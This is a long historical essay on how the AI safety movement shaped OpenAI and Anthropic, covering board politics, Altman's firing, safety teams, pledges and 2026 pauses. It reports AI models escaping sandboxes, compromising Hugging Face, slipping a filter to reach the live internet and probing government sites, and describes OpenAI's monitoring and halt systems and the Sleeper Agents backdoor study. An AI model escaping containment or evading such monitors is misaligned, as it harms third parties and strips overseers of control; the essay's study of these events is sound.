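Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He reasoned that if the money meant little to OpenAI, then OpenAI was instead gaining the approval of a funder known for worrying about AI. When effective altruists debated the grant again in 2023, some also thought the endorsement had mattered more than the money, because it made OpenAI a respectable place for the movement's members to work. Karnofsky told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel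 that faster progress does leave less time to prepare, but he thought it "highly debatable" whether OpenAI had been a bad influence. He said much of the grant's purpose was to take part in early decisions.

Karnofsky's board seat gave him significant formal influence. After Musk left in February 2018, he was one of just four directors OpenAI listed, alongside Brockman, Sutskever and Altman. Two months later, the lab published its Charter. But Karnofsky was also a director when OpenAI set up its for-profit company in 2019, so if the idea still bothered him, he did not stop it. He left the board in 2021, after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped to found Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the same year.

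### The "Safety clan"

The network's other route into OpenAI was hiring. Christiano had the longest history with the network. In 2013 he co-wrote a paper on logic with Yudkowsky and others, and as a doctoral student at Berkeley he wrote about controlling advanced AI. Amodei, a physicist by training, was already reading Altman's drafts on that subject in 2015. Miles Brundage, who came to work on policy, and Leike, who moved from DeepMind in early 2021, had both been at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosopher who joined in 2022, had worked at small research groups that the movement supported.

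In *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of her 2025 book on OpenAI, Karen Hao describes how the staff most worried about catastrophe, whom she calls the "Safety clan", recovered as a group after Amodei and others left in 2020. People on effective altruism and AI safety forums urged others to take jobs at the labs that seemed most in need of watchdogs, especially OpenAI and DeepMind. The movement's funding for AI safety research passed $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that over the previous seven years. Hao clearly dislikes effective altruism and devotes much of the chapter to its scandals, but her account of recruitment fits the job histories.

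She also thinks the worriers and the enthusiasts at OpenAI were closer than either group liked to admit. Both took it for granted that AGI would arrive, and both thought their own side should control it. This is what one would expect if they had accepted the case for AGI together and disagreed only about the warning of its dangers.

Sworn testimony gives a better view of everyday habits. According to NeuronFeed, Rosie Campbell, who joined OpenAI in 2021 and worked on AGI readiness, told the jury in *Musk v. OpenAI* that when she arrived it was "common for people to talk about AGI and safety issues". She also testified that Microsoft began using GPT-4 in India, through Bing, before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had reviewed the model. She did not think the release was dangerous, but she objected because she thought a company that expects its technology to become more powerful needs "to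 set strong precedents".

OpenAI had a body for reviewing releases, but its largest investor went ahead with a launch without waiting for it. OpenAI was slower to launch GPT-4 itself. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says that the model finished training around August 2022 and that OpenAI waited six months before releasing it. Outside experts tested the model's safety during part of that time. No law required the wait, and it is some of the better evidence that the safety staff had some influence on a product with obvious commercial value.

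### The firing

By November 2023, three directors had left that year and the board had not replaced them. The remaining six were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. McCauley was a technology entrepreneur who had joined in 2018, and D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora. On 17 November, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman.

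Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism. Toner worked at a Georgetown University research centre that Open Philanthropy had largely funded, and McCauley had been a trustee of the British charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. Sutskever and D'Angelo had no comparable ties, so the movement could explain at most two of the four votes.

The board's only stated reason that day was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications" with it, and its statement did not mention dangerous AI. Emmett Shear, whom the board appointed interim chief executive, wrote two days later that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Shear was worried about AI himself and had no obvious reason to hide such a disagreement. A law firm that later reviewed the firing for OpenAI's new board attributed it to a loss of trust and ruled out concerns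 about product safety or the pace of development.

At the 2026 trial, the former directors said much the same under oath. Toner testified that Sutskever started the process when he came to her with serious concerns. According to Robertson and Lopatto (2026), she described a "pattern of behavior" involving "honesty and candor" and said no single act was the cause. She had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. Local News Matters reported that McCauley described lies, resistance to oversight and repeated crises, and said others in the company had begun to copy Altman's dishonesty. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said.

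The complaints did not begin with the directors from effective altruism. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth. Altman called his removal an "incredible betrayal", according to Quartz (2026), and said the board gave little reason for it beyond his lack of candour. Brockman told Stratechery that the cause was "interpersonal tensions" that the company had failed to deal with in time. People on opposite sides therefore agree that the dispute was about Altman's conduct, which is hard to reconcile with the popular story of a coup by believers in AI doom.

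Risk still played a part, because some of the alleged untruths were about safety. Musk's lawyers contended that Altman had released the GPT-4 Turbo model without a safety review and had falsely said it needed none, though the jury never ruled on this. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that, after Toner wrote a paper containing some implied criticism of OpenAI's approach to safety, Altman falsely told a fellow director that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. Directors who believe a product could one day kill many people will tolerate less of this behavior than directors of a software company would, and McCauley testified that the stakes for safety "were going to get a lot higher".

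Two episodes from the following days are further evidence for the same view. Sutskever said in a 2025 deposition that when executives warned that OpenAI would collapse without Altman, Toner replied that this could be consistent with its mission. Her reply suggests a very literal reading of the charter. The board also approached Dario Amodei about replacing Altman and merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and he declined.

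### Why the staff chose Altman

According to Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Altman, Peter Thiel warned him at a dinner in Los Angeles shortly before the firing that Yudkowsky had "programmed half the people in your company to believe this stuff". Thiel had known Yudkowsky since the Singularity Summits and knew his ideas well. But he was wrong about how OpenAI's employees would act. Within three days of the firing, more than 700 of about 770 had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned.

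Money was one reason employees signed the threat to leave. OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead without Altman. Microsoft had also offered everyone a job, so signing carried little risk. But the board also did much to weaken its own position. It had told the staff almost nothing, while Altman and Brockman, according to reports that reached McCauley, were calling employees about "an evil coup". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he "never got clarity" about Altman's alleged lack of candour either, and called the board's handling of the firing "amateur city", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

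People could sign the letter and still favor caution. Campbell signed because she expected that without Altman the staff would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care less about safety. Sutskever also signed, three days after voting to dismiss Altman, because he did not want OpenAI destroyed. Since the signers could see a danger in either outcome, the letter is weak evidence of how many of them feared AI.

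Altman returned within five days. Toner and McCauley left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and the new directors included Bret Taylor, a software executive, and the economist Larry Summers. Campbell testified that she was concerned because the new members lacked "the same kind of safety experience".

The founders had wanted a board that answered to no investor, and in 2023 that board fired the chief executive just before a share sale, which an investor's representative would hardly have dared to do. The directors had the legal power to do this, but to use it they needed employees who would keep working and a partner who would keep supplying computers, and they had not arranged for either.

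### The Superalignment team

In July 2023, four months before the firing, OpenAI made its largest promise to the safety staff. It announced a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. The team would get 20 per cent of the computing power that OpenAI had "secured to date".

Those last three words made the promise smaller than it sounded. The computing power used to train leading models was growing about 4.2-fold a year, or about 311-fold over four years. If OpenAI's total supply grew at the same rate, a fifth of what it had in 2023 would be less than 0.1 per cent of what it had in 2027. The pledge was larger if "secured" included machines still on order.

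The team's best-known experiment addressed a weakness in learning from human feedback, which works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. Nobody could yet test how humans would supervise a superhuman machine, so *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) used a weak model to supervise a strong one.

1. They trained a small model, about as able as GPT-2, on a task with known answers.
2. They had it label fresh examples, mistakes included.
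3. They trained GPT-4 on those labels and compared it with a GPT-4 trained on the correct answers.

GPT-4 did better than the small model that taught it. When the training also favored GPT-4's own confident answers over its teacher's, it reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. GPT-4 had therefore done more than copy the small model's errors. It still fell short of what it could do with good supervision, however, and the method worked poorly for training reward models. This was useful early research on a problem that no customer had asked OpenAI to solve.

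OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year into its four-year plan. Sutskever and Leike resigned within hours of each other. Leike wrote in public posts that he had disagreed with the leadership about priorities for some time, that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". People familiar with the team told Fortune that month that it had never received its 20 per cent and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. Leike had an interest in the dispute and joined Anthropic within two weeks. But OpenAI published no figures to contradict him, and Altman replied that Leike was right that the company had "a lot more to do".

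### Departures and the cost of speaking

OpenAI had already dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, saying he had leaked information. Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher who had earlier worked for a charitable fund tied to effective altruism, said the document in question was a set of safety ideas he had shared with outside researchers for comment. Kokotajlo resigned the same month because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly.

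Kokotajlo's exit exposed OpenAI's practice of asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, though he estimated that the shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After the journalist Kelsey Piper reported the terms in May 2024, Altman apologised and OpenAI released former staff from them. No safety-minded organisation should have had such a rule, because a safety culture needs some people like Kokotajlo and their employer should not penalise them.

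John Schulman, who had led the work on ChatGPT, left for Anthropic in August. Late in 2024 OpenAI also closed the AGI Readiness team. Its leader, Brundage, left, as did Campbell and about half of the other members. Campbell told the court that OpenAI would find it difficult to achieve its mission "without that kind of work being done". Under cross-examination, she agreed that AI products need vast computing power, the kind Microsoft's money bought, but she did not accept that the mission necessarily needed it.

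OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, survived these closures. It grades models by how much they could help someone do grave harm, for instance through cyberattacks. The highest grade, "Critical", described abilities that no model had at the time.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them, and compromised parts of the AI company Hugging Face. Afterward, more than a thousand employees of the leading labs signed an open letter calling for slower development. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the Critical grade for cyberattacks.

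OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes what followed. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold. It had also extended its monitoring. Detectors now read a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. If those find a likely breach of an important boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to halt the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes computing power equal to about 20 per cent of what the monitored models use, which is separate from the 20 per cent promised to Superalignment.

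Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Toner, who has no reason to flatter Altman, called the pause a positive sign. It also lists four recent departures, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Joshua Achiam, who had led a team on "mission alignment".

The next halt came a month later. On 20 September an agent in training, which was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the filter that handles internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon,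 2026) adds that the company announced the wider halt hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal websites over the summer.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The idea comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, said that developers should have to produce safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, set rules for research, internal use and release. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

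### Where the new rules came from

The timing suggests that the incidents prompted the changes. OpenAI tightened its sandboxes after models escaped from one, and took training offline after an agent got online. When Stratechery's interviewer suggested that OpenAI had not seemed very concerned about security before Hugging Face, Brockman replied that the sandbox had existed and that engineers had begun building a stricter one early in the year. He also called what had happened since "a cultural change in a lot of ways", which implies that the habits were new.

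Government pressure explains less. California and the European Union had passed laws on advanced AI, and in May OpenAI (2026) published a document on how its practices fitted them. Members of Congress were pressing the labs to slow down. But President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and the laws OpenAI cites are unlikely to have led to a 35-second limit. Commercial pressure worked in both directions. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a pause could reassure investors about accidents or worry them about competitors.

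The early staff still had a part in it. Without the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI would have had no agreed threshold for Astra to cross. The company wrote the framework when the dangers it covered were mostly theoretical, though governments were by then asking labs for such policies. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra was the company's first Critical model and therefore needed stronger safeguards. When OpenAI let outsiders examine its records of the Hugging Face attack, it chose Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that tests whether people could lose control of AI. METR grew out of an organisation that Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI in 2021.

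Jasmine Wang, a member of OpenAI's safety staff, coined the word "pacing", according to a letter that she and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, wrote to the company's safety leaders after OpenAI had fired all three. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes the dispute. Balesni and Korbak said that managers had objected to how they dealt with outside safety groups, including METR. Korbak had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. Wang said OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email, using access that she had once been given for work and had been unable to get removed. OpenAI said that all three had broken rules on sensitive information more than once, and that it does not fire people for raising concerns.

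Outsiders cannot tell who is right. The case resembles Aschenbrenner's, in which OpenAI also described something as a leak that the employee described as consultation. Whatever the three did, their colleagues will have noticed that working closely with outside inspectors can be risky. The IAEA's experts would have worried about that even if every dismissal was justified.

In a post summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), Altman and Brockman have since asked for common rules requiring every lab to show that its safeguards work before it passes agreed levels of ability. They argue that a lab that holds back alone loses ground to the others. Armstrong and Bostrom had made this argument about racing years earlier, and OpenAI had been in the race for a decade when Altman and Brockman made it.

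### Which links held

The people who brought the argument into OpenAI had met it years earlier and believed it, which is as well documented for Christiano, Leike and Toner as for Legg. The argument also led to decisions that are hard to imagine without it. A philanthropic funder would not have paid $30 million for a board seat at a software start-up, and a commercial lab would have had little reason to set up Superalignment in 2023. The argument's role in Altman's dismissal is less certain. Sutskever and Murati would have had the same complaints about a chief executive in any industry, though an ordinary board would probably not have acted on them.

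The last link, a practice that survives when it requires sacrifices, failed twice. The directors lost their seats within days of using their power, and the safety team lost its computing power once products needed it. The 2026 pauses also required sacrifices, and OpenAI went through with them. The outreach had left it a threshold and some of the people who knew what to check, but it took incidents in which its models attacked another company to make OpenAI stop.

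## Anthropic, the lab founded by people from the safety movement

Dario Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020. The following year he, his sister Daniela and five other former colleagues started Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. The founders did not answer to a larger company such as Google or Microsoft when they wrote their rules, and their first funding and most of their first staff came from people who already feared advanced AI. If the outreach shaped safety culture at any lab, it should have done so at Anthropic.

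### What the founders had met before 2021

Dario Amodei seems to have heard about the promise of AGI before its dangers. In 2007, while he was a physics student at Princeton, he spoke enthusiastically to a school friend about Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and predicted that the singularity would come before 2040. The friend recalled this for a New York Times profile, which 凤凰网's *Claude创始人的魔幻半生* (2026) retells. Amodei also began reading Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky was publishing his essays. Yudkowsky told the Times that Amodei does not ask for his advice now, and that he could not remember Amodei ever doing so.

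Amodei came to effective altruism through charity. In *My donation for 2009*, a guest post for GiveWell, Amodei (2010) explained that he had found the charity evaluator in 2008 through a link on an economics blog. He gave $10,000 through GiveWell after talking at length with its staff about where the money should go. He chose a charity that improved vaccine deliveries, at about $545 per infant death averted, over one that treated tuberculosis, at an estimated $150 to $750 per death averted. The post does not mention AI. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, was unconvinced about AI at the time, and in 2012 he published a long criticism of the Singularity Institute on LessWrong. Amodei's early contact with GiveWell therefore shows little more than that he knew people who later made AI their priority.

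He was already worried about AI by 2015, when he worked at Baidu's laboratory in Sunnyvale, California. According to his former colleague Gregory Diamos, he warned that machines might soon overtake the human brain and that their developers could lose control. He also read a draft of Altman's post on regulating AI that year. He held these views before he had a job at OpenAI or owned any shares.

Daniela Amodei married Karnofsky in 2017. *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) quotes their wedding website, which described the couple as "both excited about effective altruism". In 2025 she told Wired that she did not identify with the term. Her brother said in 2023 that he was not an effective altruist either, though "very sympathetic to a lot of it". Shultz dislikes the movement and thinks the siblings are being disingenuous. The website doesn't show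 what Daniela thought about AI, but it is better evidence of her view of effective altruism than her later statement. The couple wrote it for their guests, years before the fraud of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and the movement's best-known donor, made the label embarrassing.

Karnofsky and the Amodeis shared a house in San Francisco. 虎嗅网's *起底Anthropic前史* (2026), a hostile Chinese history of the company, places it on Delano Avenue in 2016, and Open Philanthropy confirmed in a 2017 disclosure that Dario lived with Karnofsky. Two more founders, Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah, were in the same circle of friends, though accounts differ on which of them lived in the house and when. Olah had also worked directly on safety, co-writing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Dario Amodei. Kaplan's publications before 2021 were about physics and scaling, so the evidence linking him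 to the safety movement is mostly his friendships.

Less is documented about the other founders. Tom Brown had worked on the 2017 paper about human preferences. Jack Clark, a former technology journalist, had co-written a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI with Miles Brundage and others from Bostrom's institute. Both were at OpenAI at the time, and there is no clear evidence that either had encountered the safety arguments earlier. No contact with the safety movement before OpenAI is documented for Sam McCandlish, a physicist who had studied scaling with Kaplan. Benjamin Mann, whom some accounts count as an eighth founder, has named Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as an influence, but only in interviews long afterwards.

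### Why they left OpenAI

Former employees told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that the group left OpenAI mainly because it thought the company's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some also said that Dario Amodei and Altman did not get on.

At OpenAI, Amodei was already treating AI research as dangerous. While the company was still encouraging its staff to publish, he pressed for reviews of "information hazards", findings that could do harm if they got out, and made much of his team's code and internal discussion private. He wrote memos on a computer with no network connection and gave colleagues printed copies. Before training on GPT-3 began, his safety team worried that it might be AGI, which delayed Microsoft's $1 billion investment for several months. These details come from a profile in The Information,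 which 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026) translates. The fear about GPT-3 was badly wrong, but the delay strongly suggests that it was sincere.

There was also a struggle over who was in charge. According to the Times profile that 凤凰网 retells, Amodei told Altman more than once that he would resign unless Greg Brockman stayed out of the GPT work. In December 2018, researcher Joshua Achiam urged Altman not to make Amodei the company's chief ethics officer. Achiam wanted people with different views to share the job, preferably including outsiders, so that a head of research would not be judging whether he had followed his own rules. Amodei argued with him face to face, raised his voice, and insisted that nobody was better suited to the post.

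Achiam was asking for what the IAEA's experts had asked of nuclear operators, a safety check independent of the people running production. Amodei's reply resembles the reasoning that had led Altman and Musk to start OpenAI, except that the person to be trusted with AI was now Amodei himself. Much of this account comes from anonymous sources who spoke years later, when Amodei had become their employer's main competitor, and he declined to be interviewed, so its tone may be unfair to him. The quarrel alone could explain a resignation, but not why people who had just built GPT-3, and could have gotten almost any salary they asked for at Google, set up a company with a body of outsiders to choose its directors.

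### Tallinn's money

Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. He had invested late in DeepMind and was only a minor shareholder there. The other investors in Anthropic's round included Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funded Open Philanthropy, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Schmidt was introduced personally by Dario Amodei's wife, so not every investor came through the outreach network.

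Bankman-Fried led Anthropic's second funding round, which raised $580 million, in April 2022. His exchange collapsed that November, a jury convicted him of fraud a year later, and the administrators of his bankrupt companies sold the shares. By then Google and Amazon had become Anthropic's main investors. Anthropic had therefore relied mainly on money from effective altruists and their friends for about two years.

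The team that built GPT-3 could probably have raised $124 million from ordinary venture capitalists in 2021. It is less clear that those investors would have accepted the same terms, since Anthropic had no product and its founders wanted to reserve the right to put safety ahead of profit. Tallinn has since praised the company's attention to safety, but he has also described its existence as a form of proliferation and said he is not sure anyone should be doing this work.

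### The office of about forty people

Ivan Vendrov worked at Anthropic from the autumn of 2022 until the following May. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) describes a cramped office with about forty people on two floors in San Francisco's financial district. He warns that he held a junior post, wrote little down at the time, and gives the gist of conversations, not the exact words.

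In one of those conversations, over lunch, somebody remarked that they were all there because they were worried about "x-risk", the network's shorthand for threats to humanity's survival. Vendrov's teammate said that some of them just found the technology cool and wanted to build things with it. After an awkward pause, the first speaker nodded and they changed the subject. So even when the whole company could eat lunch together, its employees did not all feel the same way about the danger. But people assumed that their colleagues were worried, and the teammate had to tell them otherwise.

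Roose and Newton (2026), in *Machine Gods*, describe the same period as one when fewer than 200 people obsessed over safety and treated business as an afterthought. Vendrov remembers it differently. He had hoped to help decide how the company should use its models for good, but found within weeks that it had settled on dull products such as automated customer support, to earn revenue so that it could raise more money and train bigger models. When he complained that he had no time for projects he believed in, his manager advised him to work longer hours. That advice falls some way short of what the IAEA's experts wanted, which was for safety work to be done without undue pressure. Vendrov also says that the leaders responded well to criticism. After a sushi chef cooked for the staff one evening, a co-founder wrote to everyone that it had made him uncomfortable and that he would rather they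 served rice and beans.

One decision from 2022 supports the kinder view. Anthropic had a working chatbot by the summer but kept it for internal research, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT and became the market leader. Anthropic gave up a great deal commercially by waiting, though no law or customer had required it to.

Hiring did much to sustain concern about AI safety at Anthropic. Nolan reports that most early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism. Evan Hubinger, who now leads alignment science at the company, came from MIRI. In January 2024 he and his colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, for which they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. They had built, inside a commercial lab,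 a small version of a machine Bostrom had described, which behaves well until it no longer needs to.

Joe Carlsmith later made a similar move. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) looks back on his almost seven years at the funder, where he led a team that examined whether AI would come soon, advance fast, have large effects and turn out badly. He had also written long reports on whether AI systems would seek power or scheme against their makers. His new job was to help design Claude's character and the document that describes it. He thought AI had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, counted Anthropic among the companies that might cause this, and believed no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He joined anyway because he believed he could improve the odds from inside, the same reasoning Open Philanthropy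 had used when it paid for a seat on OpenAI's board.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use when handling germs. Models at the time were at level 2. A model reached level 3 if it could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping somebody make a biological weapon, or if it showed the first signs of being able to act on its own.

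1. Researchers tested a model for the next level's dangerous abilities whenever the effective computing power behind it had grown fourfold, and at least every three months.
2. If the model had those abilities, the company had to protect it to that level's standard, both against thieves and against users who meant harm.
3. If the protections were not ready, the company had to stop, either by pausing training or by keeping the model back until they were.

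With the third step, Anthropic agreed in advance to a condition under which it would halt, at a calm time when no launch was pending. No other leading lab had done so in such detail.

The idea for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came from the outreach network. ARC Evals, the part of Paul Christiano's research centre that soon became METR, had worked out the general scheme, and Anthropic credited ARC Evals when it published the policy. Christiano had once been Yudkowsky's co-author, so his career connects MIRI to a rule in Anthropic's policy. Nothing at DeepMind or OpenAI can be traced to the network as clearly.

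Under the policy, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections in May 2025, because it could no longer rule out through testing that the model would help a novice make a weapon. The company filtered what users could ask and what the model could answer, though no regulator had required it to. The filters took computing power and annoyed some customers who had asked harmless questions.

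The policy's weak point was who enforced it. It made one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, answerable for it, and from October 2024 that was Kaplan, also the chief science officer. Karnofsky joined the company in 2025 to work on the policy and reports to Kaplan, according to 凤凰网. Achiam's 2018 objection applies here almost unchanged.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. Kaplan told TIME that nobody would benefit if the company stopped training while competitors went ahead. In the new version, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised regular public reports on the risks of its models.

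This argument has some merit. A careful lab that stops may leave the lead to a careless one, and a promise that managers no longer intend to keep is worse than none. But it was already clear in 2023 that rivals might not stop. The promise was valuable because it would hold even if they didn't, and the company withdrew it before ever having to stop anything. Kaplan gave the same reason that Yudkowsky had complained of hearing from AGI builders in 2008.

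METR examined one of the new reports in October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misaligned behaviour was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and much less because of the company's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the same methods would detect a rise in risk. Based on examples left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

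Anthropic had let the reviewers see the material that supported this unflattering verdict. Organisations that practise safety for show do not usually do that. But METR could only publish an opinion, whereas under the 2023 policy a failure of safeguards would, at least in principle, have stopped the work.

### The trust and the pledges

The founders also tried to limit their own power. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of outsiders with no financial stake in the company who elect some of its directors. It began with a minority of board seats and was due to gain a majority over time. The founders chose its first five trustees, whom Anthropic named in 2023, from people they trusted in and around the AI safety and effective altruism movements. Christiano was one, and another was Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND research organisation and had once worked at Bostrom's institute. Neil Buddy Shah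 had been a managing director of GiveWell, Kanika Bahl ran a charity that GiveWell supported, and Zach Robinson led an effective altruist organisation.

Christiano and Matheny have since left the trust, and the directors it has chosen include Jay Kreps, a software executive, and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix. Both are the kind of director that any large technology company would want.

According to Anthropic's filing for its share sale, which Fortune analysed in October 2026, the trust elects a majority of the board. Through a company they own, the seven founders hold a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else. That control lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Ordinary shareholders have almost no say, so an impatient investor cannot force a launch. Only the trust can restrain the founders, and its powers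 have no end date but can be amended.

Legal power was not enough for OpenAI's directors in 2023, and Anthropic's trustees have not yet had to use theirs. If they did, they would be acting against founders who hired much of the staff, and employees with valuable shares would have the same reasons to sign a protest letter as OpenAI's employees did.

The pledges to give away shares are meant to weaken those reasons. When Vendrov received his offer, the recruiter asked whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity and mentioned that all the co-founders had. He found it slightly unclear whether the offer depended on his answer, and said yes. The founders have now each pledged 80 per cent. A recruiter at an ordinary start-up probably wouldn't ask for such a pledge. The practice comes directly from effective altruism, which has asked its members for lifelong giving pledges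 since 2009.

Expecting to give the money away probably makes people less greedy on their own behalf, but it may not make them more cautious. Somebody who plans to give a fortune to good causes has an unselfish reason to want the fortune to be large. If those causes include AI safety groups, the groups come to depend on the share price of the company they ought to be criticising. Shultz quotes the writer Jasmine Sun, who spoke to dozens of employees before the listing and found that talk about it was mostly about where to give the money.

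### Past 5,000 employees

The staff has grown more than a hundredfold since Vendrov's first day. Three former employees and two other people who know the company told Nolan that it has at times struggled to maintain its concern for safety as it has grown.

Dario Amodei tries to maintain Anthropic's safety culture mainly by writing and speaking to staff. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) summarises a Washington Post account of how he leads through essays, long internal memos and twice-monthly addresses that staff call "Dario Vision Quests". According to The Information's profile, he opens a long document at these addresses and speaks at length about AI, war and society. He has also had the company's economists model how the singularity would affect American output and unemployment. One investor compared him to a religious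 leader. His memos and addresses keep AI safety in front of thousands of people who never read LessWrong. But they also tie the culture to one man, and a new engineer can learn from them what the chief executive fears without learning who has the authority to halt a training run.

Amodei has kept some rules even when they hurt the company. In February 2026, the same month it dropped its promise to pause, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the government declared the company a supply chain risk. Some investors complained to The Information, in the profile that 凤凰网 translated, that Amodei would not take advice about the conflict. DeepMind's founders had asked for a similar restriction and later gave it up. But neither of Anthropic's bans concerns AI escaping human control, and people could support both without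 ever having heard of Bostrom.

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on the main training of new models, publicly resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought the safety work was inadequate given the pressure around it, though he did not call it fake. His reason was that researchers who could see the hazards carried on, expecting a competitor to go faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

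Coxon's evidence about Anthropic itself is limited. The three years that the headlines mention were mostly at OpenAI, and estimates of his time at Anthropic run from six weeks to four months. Ben Goertzel, who employed Legg at Webmind in 2000 and has little patience with predictions of doom, reported in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that Coxon had moved in effective altruist circles before he joined any lab. Coxon had also reportedly received a scholarship from one of the movement's foundations in 2022, though Goertzel admits that the exact sum is gossip. Goertzel concludes that Coxon was a long-standing believer who chose his timing deliberately. That may be so, but Coxon left two months before his shares would have vested, which would be odd timing for a publicity campaign. Though Goertzel did not intend it, his findings suggest that the warnings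 brought into the labs at least one person who was prepared to give up money and leave.

Two current employees publicly agreed with him, which was more unusual than the resignation itself. Hubinger wrote the next day, "Jacob is correct here", and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. He believed that the company was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Few heads of safety in any industry could write that about their employer and expect to keep their jobs. But until 2024 some of Anthropic's severance agreements barred criticism of the company, as McCandlish acknowledged on LessWrong when others raised the matter.

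So people at Anthropic notice dangers and talk about them freely. The problem is with the third part of a safety culture, acting on those dangers when it requires sacrifice. During the summer, Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, got out of their test environments and into real computer systems. Anthropic paused some evaluations while it added safeguards, and said it would "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". OpenAI's first response was much the same, though the two labs had very different founders. Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on the industry to slow down and explained why his own company would go on building.

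### The listing and the statement against the company

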